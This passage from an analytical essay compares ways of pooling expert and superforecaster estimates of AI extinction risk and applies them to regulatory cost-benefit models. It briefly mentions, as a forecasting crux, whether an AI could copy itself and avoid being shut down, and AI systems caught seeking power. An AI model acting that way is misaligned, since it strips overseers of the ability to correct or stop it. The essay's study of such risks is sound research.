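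The XPT's organisers later deliberately selected people by their views on AI risk. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the tournament, describes bringing together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Treating each group as one forecaster gives a linear pool of 12.6% and a geometric pool of 1.8%. This sevenfold difference is large, but much smaller than the 250-fold difference between consulting only one group and consulting only the other.

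### What counts as a catastrophe

The same two groups disagreed much less about the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years. These outcomes included extinction, as well as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The linear and geometric pools of these forecasts are both about 35%, so the choice of pooling rule makes little difference here.

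Smaller changes, such as making a forecast conditional, can also matter. Among XPT superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Quoting the conditional figure as the overall risk would overstate the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold.

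LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. For the death of over a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median expert gave 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than experts did in the XPT, but they thought the smaller disaster slightly more likely in LEAP, so their low estimates of extinction don't mean that they expect AI to be harmless.

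People can interpret even an identical question as describing different events. At the Summit, one respondent said it wouldn't count as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even after humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment significantly more likely. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the respondents' disagreement was about AI rather than the meaning of the question.

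The answer format also affects the results. AI researchers gave a mean probability of 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, although the median was 5% for both. The first question required people to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have discouraged very high answers. If so, the format affected the linear pool far more than the median.

### Percentages and odds

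The largest effect in the comparison comes from a survey of 912 US college graduates that accompanied the XPT. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

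The follow-up introduced both a new format and a list of example events, most of them rare. The examples may have pulled people's answers down, just as a percentage scale may lead people to think in whole numbers between 1 and 99. An experiment would have to vary the format and the examples separately to show which mattered more. Similar influences may have affected the XPT, whose background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%.

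AI Impacts doubts that the format explains its own results. A researcher who meant 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought hard about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't. If thinking about the question led people to much smaller numbers, the more thoughtful group should have given lower answers. These are good reasons to think that most researchers don't actually believe the risk is one in 30 million, but the format could still have a smaller effect. Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez that nobody yet knows how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events.

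Even a much weaker effect could change the pooled forecast more than the choice between the linear and geometric pools does. If the new format and examples moved AI experts' log-odds by a third as much as the public's, their probabilities would fall by a factor of about 80, and the XPT experts' median would drop from 3% to about 0.04%. No pooling rule could correct for this shift, because it would move nearly everyone's answers in the same direction. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings of its extinction question at random, so it could measure the effect on AI researchers by adding a "1 in X" version to its next survey.

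## What the experts disagree about, and which rule fits it

A government choosing between a linear and a geometric pool needs some idea of why the forecasters disagree. Two people who say 20% and 0.12% may have rival models of the world, one of which is right, or they may have separate pieces of evidence, or they may have misjudged the same evidence in different ways. Tammet and colleagues work out the correct pooled probability for cases like these and measure how much someone loses by using the wrong rule.

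Their example of rival models works like the box with two coins. A question about "Cambridge" could refer to the English city or the American one. If both readings are equally likely, the right answer is the average of the two cities' probabilities.

Their example of separate evidence is one AI model that sees an image and another that sees the accompanying text. If both start from even odds and both give a probability of 80%, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If they start from another prior, the product must be divided by the prior odds so that the prior counts only once, as with the two doctors.

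If two people start from the same prior and read the same evidence correctly, they will give the same number, and any average of their forecasts will equal it. The fact that averaging log-odds is exact when people share the same evidence is therefore a weaker argument for the geometric pool than it sounds. The geometric pool beats the linear pool only if the forecasters have made particular kinds of error, such as both doubling their log-odds or erring by equal factors in opposite directions.

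The same two forecasts can therefore support very different conclusions:

| Why the forecasters say 20% and 0.12% | Correct rule | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models, equally likely to be right | Average the probabilities | 10.1% |
| Same evidence, equal and opposite errors in log-odds | Average the log-odds | 1.7% |
| Separate evidence, shared prior of 10% | Multiply the odds and correct for the prior | 0.27% |
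| Separate evidence, shared prior of 1% | Same | 2.9% |
| Separate evidence, shared prior of 0.1% | Same | 23% |

### The cost of using the wrong rule

Tammet and colleagues measure the loss with a betting game. In each round, a gambler bets all their money at even odds, splitting it between an event and its opposite in proportion to the pooled probability. If that probability is 80%, the gambler ends the round with 1.6 times their money if the event happens and 0.4 times if it doesn't. In the long run, a gambler's money grows fastest if they use the correct probability, so the shortfall in growth measures the error. The unit is the bit, and losing one bit means ending up with half as much money as the correct probability would have produced.

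When experts have separate evidence, averaging their probabilities loses 0.089 bits a round compared with multiplying their odds, and averaging their log-odds loses 0.070. After 100 rounds of betting, a gambler who averaged the probabilities has about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplied the odds. When the forecasts are rival readings of the same evidence, multiplying the odds loses 0.085 bits a round, while averaging the log-odds loses only 0.002.

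That last figure is small because the linear and geometric pools nearly coincide for pairs like 30% and 80%. The choice between them matters more for 20% and 0.12%. With that pair, averaging log-odds when the forecasts are rival models loses 0.14 bits, dozens of times as much, and the opposite mistake loses 0.08 bits.

Many decisions don't depend on which pooling rule is used. With two equally weighted forecasters, the average probability, the geometric pool and the multiplied odds all exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. This is because 50% is the midpoint of both the probability and log-odds scales, so forecasts of 60% and 40% cancel out on either.

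No other threshold has this property. At the example policy's threshold of 2%, the linear pool favours adoption whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 4%, so one forecast of 20% is enough whatever the other is. The geometric pool favours adoption only if the product of the odds is above (1/49)², or 1/2,401. If one forecast is 20%, the other must be at least 0.17%, so 0.12% is slightly too low.

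Tammet and colleagues also test decisions in which one mistake is worse than the other. A system must either release an answer or send it for human review, and releasing a faulty answer counts as a loss of 1 unit. If a review counts as a loss of half a unit, the system should send an answer for review when the chance of a fault is above 50%, and the rules do equally well. If a review counts as a fifth of a unit, that threshold falls to 20%, and averaging on either scale does worse than necessary when the evidence is separate. In their example, the avoidable loss (the loss beyond that of someone who knew the outcome) is 0.182 units a round, about 10% above the minimum of 0.165. The 20% threshold is still ten times as high as the example policy's.

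This also limits what a government can learn from forecasting tournaments about rare catastrophes. A Brier score is equivalent to adding up the losses from decisions at every threshold from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Thresholds below 2% get only 2% of the weight, so a rule could have the best Brier score and still be a poor guide to the example policy.

The simulations have two forecasters and a known relationship between them. For AI risk, that relationship is what people need to find out.

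### Eight weeks of argument

The most direct evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on an adversarial collaboration, a project where opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. It brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists worried about AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

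Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the public and political response to AI. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

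These final medians are the two forecasts in the table above. With equal weights, a government would adopt the example policy at the linear pool's 10.1% and reject it at the geometric pool's 1.7%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had said. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants in the XPT also failed to persuade each other, despite incentives to share good arguments.

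### The questions that would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that will have answers by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and many about its general capabilities, were weaker cruxes.

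Part of the reason is arithmetic. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it above 1%, because then 0.1% would already be too low. Small expected changes therefore don't prove that someone is closed to evidence.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Conditional Trees*, which turned interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 forecasting questions. Experts found questions about both alignment and concrete harms informative, while superforecasters cared mainly about the harms. For the eight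 superforecasters who rated the questions, the most useful one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. Even that was only about 6% as useful as learning directly whether AI would cause extinction. The samples are small. Because every expert was worried and every superforecaster was sceptical, the difference could also come from either their training or their views on risk.

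The two sides of the adversarial collaboration agreed on some large questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their forecasts of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years were also close, but they differed greatly about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

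The Forecasting Research Institute, summarizing the panel's written explanations in the 2026 LEAP survey, reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Some also thought AI would play a part in nearly every possible catastrophe, while others treated dangers such as pandemics as largely separate. This dispute is partly about what counts as an AI catastrophe, and no pooling rule can resolve it.

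### How well the rival-models reading fits

The sceptics and the concerned group had shared most of what they knew, so there was probably little separate evidence left to add up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Their disagreement seems to come more from using different models than from random error in applying the same one.

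A theorem by Robert Aumann supports the same conclusion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality must end up with the same probability. The two groups ended up with different probabilities, so at least one of these conditions fails. If they don't share a prior, then multiplying the odds is wrong too, because that rule requires a shared prior.

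But a failure to converge is weaker evidence than it seems. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys scholars who had taken part in such projects, and only about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted. People often keep their opinions after a debate on any subject. The organisers had also looked for people whose AI risk forecasts were below 1% or above 10%, which would produce two camps even if opinion varied continuously.

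The disagreement could also come from stable biases. If it were only random error, eight more weeks of thought should have pulled these deliberately chosen extremes towards the middle, but the sceptics' median barely moved. A temperament that always makes someone's estimates too high would persist. The institute raises the possibility of personality differences, noting that the sceptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question. If temperament pushed the two groups' estimates equally far from the truth in opposite directions, measured in log-odds, the geometric pool's 1.7% would be right. But nobody has shown that these biases exist or that they are equal.

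A harder problem for the rival-models reading is that experts may already have allowed for one another's views. In the mixture argument, each forecast is the risk if that expert's model is right. But the organisers asked for each participant's overall probability, which should already include some chance that the other side is right. Suppose the concerned group's own model implies a 40% risk, but they report 20% because they think the sceptics are equally likely to be right. If the sceptics make no such allowance, a government that averages 20% and 0.12% gives the concerned group's model only a quarter of the weight. The result is about 10%, whereas equal weights on the two models would give about 20%.

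The sceptics can't have allowed much for the chance that the concerned group's model is right. If that model implied even a 20% risk, a forecast of 0.12% would put that chance at 0.6% at most.

If both sides made the same allowance for the other's model, the linear pool would still be correct, because one side's estimate would fall by as much as the other's rose, but the geometric pool would change. If the models imply 40% and 0.01%, the linear pool is 20% and the geometric pool is 0.8%. If each side then gives the other's model a weight of one tenth, they report 36% and 4%. The linear pool stays at 20%, while the geometric pool rises to 13%. Someone using the geometric pool therefore needs to know how far the forecasters have already deferred to each other.

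Some evidence suggests that experts don't each hold a single model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement between experts. Those forecasts covered many questions about AI, not only its risks.

The rival-models reading fits the gap between the two groups better than the alternatives do, though this conclusion is not secure. It fits the differences inside each group much less well. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, although they shared much of their outlook. It is hard to believe that anyone had the evidence to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk, so much of that spread is probably noise, which is the best case for averaging log-odds.

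### Averaging within schools, then across them

This suggests pooling the forecasts in two stages. An analyst first sorts the forecasters into schools of thought and averages the log-odds within each school, then averages the schools' probabilities, weighting each school by how likely it is to be right.

On the example panel, suppose the forecasters at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% belong to a school that expects slow change, and those at 10% and 50% to one that expects AI to overtake humans quickly. The first school's log-odds average −6.90, or 0.10%. The second school's average −1.10, or 25%. With equal weights on the schools, the pooled risk is

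0.5 × 0.10% + 0.5 × 25% = 12.6%

If each school's weight is instead proportional to its size, the result is 10.1%. The government would adopt the example policy in either case.

The procedure limits how much tiny forecasts can lower the pooled risk. If the lowest forecaster said zero, only her school's figure would fall to zero, and the pooled risk would still be 12.5%.

Its weakness is that someone has to draw the boundaries:

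| Schools | Equal weight per school | Equal weight per person |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% / the other four | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.01%, 0.1% / 1%, 10%, 50% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% / 10%, 50% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| The lowest four / 50% | 25.2% | 10.3% |
| Each person a separate school | 12.2% | 12.2% |

Using the geometric pool (the first row) means assuming that all the experts share a model, while using the linear pool (the last row) means assuming that no two of them do. Giving each school equal weight can also produce a result well above the linear pool's, because it can give a lone forecaster as much influence as all the others combined.

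An analyst who sorted people by their forecasts could get almost any of these results, so it would be better to sort them by their reasoning before looking at the probabilities. A survey could ask whether they trust untested theoretical arguments, or when they expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that neither of its groups was a monolith, so two schools may be too few. But people who rely on each other's judgement shouldn't count as separate schools. Both groups said that a change of mind among their peers would be highly informative, which suggests that eleven people with similar views provide much less information than eleven independent sources.

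### What would settle the matter

The easiest improvement would be for surveys to ask each forecaster how likely the other side's account is to be right, and what the risk would be under each account. If forecasters agreed about the risk under each account and differed only about which account to believe, the rival-models reading would be correct, and a government would need to pool only their answers about which account is right. If they also disagreed about the risk under each account, some of the gap between their forecasts would have another cause.

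Researchers could also test the pooling rules on past questions with known answers, where two camps had shared their evidence and still disagreed. They could pool the camps' forecasts by averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and by averaging log-odds (the geometric pool), then see which pooled forecasts were closer to how often the events happened. They would need many such questions, especially at low probabilities.

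By 2030, most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will have answers. These can show which school deserves more weight only where the schools made different predictions. Suppose the concerned group had given METR's discovery a 60% chance and the sceptics 30%. If it happened, equal weights would become two thirds and one third, and the linear pool of their current forecasts would rise from 10.1% to 13.4%. If both had given it the same probability, the weights wouldn't change, however alarming the discovery was. The absence of a disaster by 2030 would also be weak evidence for either school, because the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by then at only 0.3%.

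Recent events already offer a little evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that experts underestimated it and superforecasters underestimated it by more, as they had on the XPT's AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, so both respond to evidence. Faster progress counts against a date as late as 2450 and gives some reason to put more weight on the concerned school. It is much weaker evidence on whether an AI that overtakes humans would kill them, and the sceptics had mostly expected very capable AI this century.

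## What the differences do to expected costs and the case for regulation

For the XPT's forecasts of extinction from AI, the linear pool is roughly 10 to 18 times the geometric pool. The choice between them changes the case for a rule only if its cost is justified under the linear pool but not under the geometric pool. To identify such rules, a government has to express the loss from extinction and the cost of the rule in the same units, usually money.

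### Putting a price on the pooled risk

US agencies already put a price on small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, the total a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together are expected to save one of their lives. At a value of $13.2 million, for example, people would want $132 to face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, according to US Coast Guard guidance. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central figure for 2026 as $14.1 million, within a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Transportation Department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025.

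At $14.1 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,800 trillion, more than 160 times the country's annual output. Suppose a rule would remove 1% of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, again in relative terms. The table shows what the rule would be worth under each way of pooling the XPT forecasts. It counts only American deaths and, for now, gives a death in 2090 the same weight as a death tomorrow.

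| Pooling method | Pooled risk | Value of removing 1% of it | Rule costing $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, extremized by 2.5 from 50% | 1 in 800,000 | $60 million | Reject |
| Geometric pool | 0.43% | $210 billion | Adopt |
| Median | 1.0% | $480 billion | Adopt |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 2.5 from 0.1% | 3.7% | $1.8 trillion | Adopt |
| Linear pool | 4% to 8% | $1.9 to $3.8 trillion | Adopt |

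A $100 billion rule that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.21%. The linear pool, the geometric pool and the median are all above that threshold, so a government could adopt the rule without choosing between them. Extremizing from 50% reverses the decision because it lowers the estimate to 1 in 800,000. At that probability, even eliminating the entire risk would be worth only $6 billion, less than the $100 billion cost.

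For more expensive rules, the linear and geometric pools lead to different decisions. If a rule removes 1% of the risk and costs between $210 billion and $1.9 trillion (the upper limit could be as high as $3.8 trillion), a government using the linear pool would adopt it and one using the geometric pool would reject it. The decisions can also differ for a $100 billion rule that removes less of the risk. Under the geometric pool, that rule is worth adopting only if it removes at least 0.49% of the risk, while under the linear pool the threshold is 0.05% or lower. Few people could say confidently whether an AI law would remove 0.1% of the risk or 1%.

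### Small risks and distant losses

The official range for the value of a life is wide enough to change a close decision. If a life is valued at $6.6 million, the rule is worth $96 billion under the geometric pool, slightly less than it costs.

A larger problem is that economists estimate these values from small risks. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers either ask people what they would pay or observe what they spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. These risks are often around 1 in 10,000. Removing 1% of a 0.43% risk lowers each person's chance of dying by about 4 in 100,000, which is worth roughly $600 to them and is well within the range researchers study. Removing 1% of an 8% risk lowers it by 8 in 10,000, which would be worth more than $11,000. Many people couldn't afford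 that, so their willingness to pay probably rises less than proportionally. The table's dollar values therefore probably overstate the gap between the linear and geometric pools. They also leave out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born, so they could all be far too low.

The timing of the loss matters even more. The health department discounts future benefits at 3% and 7% a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the next 75 years, discounting cuts the rule's value under the geometric pool from $210 billion to $82 billion at 3% and $39 billion at 7%. Both values are below the rule's $100 billion cost, so the rule is no longer justified under that pool. It is still justified under the linear pool, where it is worth at least $760 billion at 3% and $360 billion at 7%.

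Kearsley also assumes that the value of a life rises by 1.117% a year, in line with projected earnings. If that growth continued until 2100, the geometric figure at a 3% discount rate would rise to $111 billion, and the government would adopt the rule after all. Discounting matters less if most of the danger falls in the next decade. If a survey covers only the risk by 2100, its results don't show how soon respondents expect the danger.

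Agencies don't have to decide by these sums alone. The Coast Guard's guidance warns economists against using them as the only test of whether a regulation is justified, partly because some statutes require or forbid particular rules. Agencies can also decline to price a benefit. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises that agency for no longer putting a monetary value on the benefits of cleaner air, and argues that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty. An agency that considers those benefits too uncertain to price would probably not accept a monetary value for avoiding extinction.

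### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the same values but lets people's willingness to pay fall as they give up more of their income. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a society that faces a one-off risk of extinction in ten years and divides its income until then between consumption and reducing the risk. Spending is at its best level when

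spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and a $10 million life is worth about 180 years. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on safety.

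In his full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

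| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending drops to zero at low risks because even the first dollar, which is the most useful, costs more than it saves. With Jones's other inputs, this happens when the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. If the annual risk is constant, the XPT forecasts imply ten-year risks of about 0.05% with the geometric pool, 0.13% with the median and just under 1.2% with the linear pool. A government using this model would therefore spend nothing if it relied on the geometric pool or the median, but between 17% and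 18% of GDP with the linear pool.

That contrast depends on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly until 2100. If all the risk fell in the next ten years, the geometric pool would justify spending about 7% of GDP, and the linear pool 30% or more. Jones's figures for the effectiveness of spending are also assumptions, and it is hard to see what a safety programme costing a sixth of national income would buy. The model is more useful for showing how strongly the justified spending depends on the risk than for setting a budget.

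Jones acknowledges the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks spread evenly between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in a third of the runs. When he allows risks of up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the best level is zero in about an eighth of the runs.

These averages pool the best budgets rather than the risks. Each run calculates the best budget for someone who knows the true inputs, but a real government must choose one budget without knowing them. If only the risk is uncertain, the government should use the linear pool's average risk of 1%, because the expected loss is proportional to the risk. It should then spend 15.8%, whereas averaging the best budgets over the same range of risks gives only about 14%.

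Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Even at a risk of about 1%, which they describe as the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, the planner in their model would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it.

Both papers show how survey figures can be used in a policy argument. Jones cites the survey of AI researchers but uses 1% as a more conservative baseline. His recommendation would be larger if he used any of the survey's published medians or means.

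### The benefits of going ahead

In the spending model, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. The earlier *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) examines whether people should use it at all if it makes them much richer but might kill everyone.

In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant annual risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% annual risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That risk is worth taking because the loss is smaller than the 10% gain, but a 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, which is more than AI adds.

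As people get richer, they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop using the AI. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. At an annual extinction risk of 1%, people should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

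Jones also works out the largest one-off risk worth accepting for permanent growth of 10% a year instead of 2%:

| γ | AI brings growth only | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The XPT's geometric pool of 0.43% is below every limit in the table, so a government relying on it would always go ahead. The linear pool of 4% to 8% is too high if AI brings only growth and γ is 3, and may be too high if γ is 2. It is well below the limits if AI halves death rates. For the survey of AI researchers, the pooling method doesn't change the decision in any of the six cases, because the 5% median and the 16.2% mean are both above the limits of 4.9% and 1.9% and below the other four.

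Longer lives have such a large effect because the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't apply to them. When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, whereas halving death rates raises it to 29%. Medical progress can therefore matter as much to the decision as the choice between the linear and geometric pools.

The model compares using AI only with never using it. This makes using AI look better than it would if compared with a more cautious option. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows the economy to grow by means other than AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

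### What a delay would cost

Experts expect rapid AI progress to bring large medical and economic benefits. In June and July 2026, LEAP asked its panel what rapid and slow progress would bring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 are 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Experts also expect rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year by 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

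The panel expects much smaller gains in life satisfaction. Most of its median forecasts for the global average are about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 by 2040, close to today's 5.44, however fast AI advances. If that is right, extra consumption adds little to wellbeing, which supports using a high γ in Jones's model.

LEAP allows a rough comparison of the benefits and risks. In the previous wave, the median expert's probability of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a 40-year-old American with about 41 years left would lose 3.3 years in expectation, much less than the ten-year gain in life expectancy. But these figures use medians, and if the panel's means were as far above its medians as in the survey of AI researchers, the extra risk would be about 26 points and the loss 10.5 years,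 slightly more than the gain. Also, most of the people who would live ten years longer in 2100 are not yet born, while a catastrophe could kill people alive now.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because without it everyone alive today will die anyway. If people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years, launching it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

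Waiting can still be worthwhile if the technology is becoming safer. Bostrom balances the falling risk of a disastrous launch against the number of people who die while they wait. In his basic model, if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 19%. If safety work reduces it by 50% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is about 3.4%. Entering the survey figures as the starting risk gives these delays:

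| Starting risk | Safety improves 10% a year | Safety improves 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, geometric pool (0.43%) | None | None |
| XPT, linear pool (4% to 8%) | None | 3 to 15 months |
| AI researchers, median (5%) | None | 7 months |
| AI researchers, mean (16.2%) | None | 2.3 years |
| Summit, median (25%) | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| Summit, mean (34%) | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |

These inputs don't match the model exactly, because the surveys asked about different events, but the choice between median and mean can still change the delay by years. That choice makes no difference when the risk is low and safety work is slow, because people would then lose more by waiting than they gained in safety. With a 3% discount rate, people care less about living for centuries, so the delays at higher risks get longer. If safety isn't improving and the risk is 50% or more, it is best never to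 launch.

Much of the model's case for speed depends on its estimate of 1,400 years of life and on counting only existing people. By the same arithmetic, killing 97% of the population at once would be worthwhile if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would reject that bargain, which suggests that adding up years of life leaves out something they care about. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards the support for faster development in Bostrom's paper as abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65, so not everyone whose life Bostrom hopes to extend wants to take the risk.

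### Pooling the risk together with the effect of a rule

The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees on how much a rule would achieve. Experts disagree about that too, and pooling their estimates of it separately from their risk forecasts can give a result that none of them believes.

Suppose expert A puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and thinks a rule would remove 1% of it, while expert B puts the risk at 1% and thinks the rule would remove 20% of it. Their average risk is 20.5% and their average reduction is 10.5%, and multiplying these averages gives a reduction of 2.2 percentage points. But A expects the rule to lower the risk by 0.4 points and B expects 0.2, an average of 0.3.

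If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, as in the example policy, a government that multiplied the averages would value the rule at about 21.5 units and would happily pay 10. A thinks it is worth 4 units and B thinks it is worth 2, so the government would be adopting a rule that both its advisers oppose. The general relationship is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

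The covariance here is negative because the expert who sees more danger expects the rule to help less. This is plausible, since someone who thinks superintelligent AI would be almost impossible to control may see little point in reporting requirements, while someone who mainly fears misuse may expect them to help.

The geometric pool can also go wrong in a different way, even when the government pools the risk both with and without the rule. Without the rule, A's forecast of 40% and B's of 1% give a geometric pool of 7.6%. With the rule, their forecasts are 39.6% and 0.8%, which give 6.8%. The pooled risk falls by 0.8 points, although A expects a fall of only 0.4 points and B expects 0.2. This happens because B's fall from 1% to 0.8% is large in log-odds, and the geometric pool applies part of it to a risk several times as large as B's. At a price of 5 units, both experts would reject the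 rule, but the government would adopt it. With the linear pool, the risk falls from 20.5% to 20.2%, which matches the average fall of 0.3 points that the experts expect.

It is therefore better to ask each expert for the risk with and without the rule, and to subtract before pooling. The choice of formula may then matter much less. A expects the rule to reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points and B expects 0.2, so the linear pool is 0.30 points and the geometric pool is 0.28. For the same experts' overall risks, the linear pool is 20.5% and the geometric pool is 7.6%. The geometric pool of the reductions cannot be calculated if any expert thinks the rule would increase the risk, because a negative number has no log-odds. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would increase the risk, and a forecast like theirs can be included only in the linear pool.

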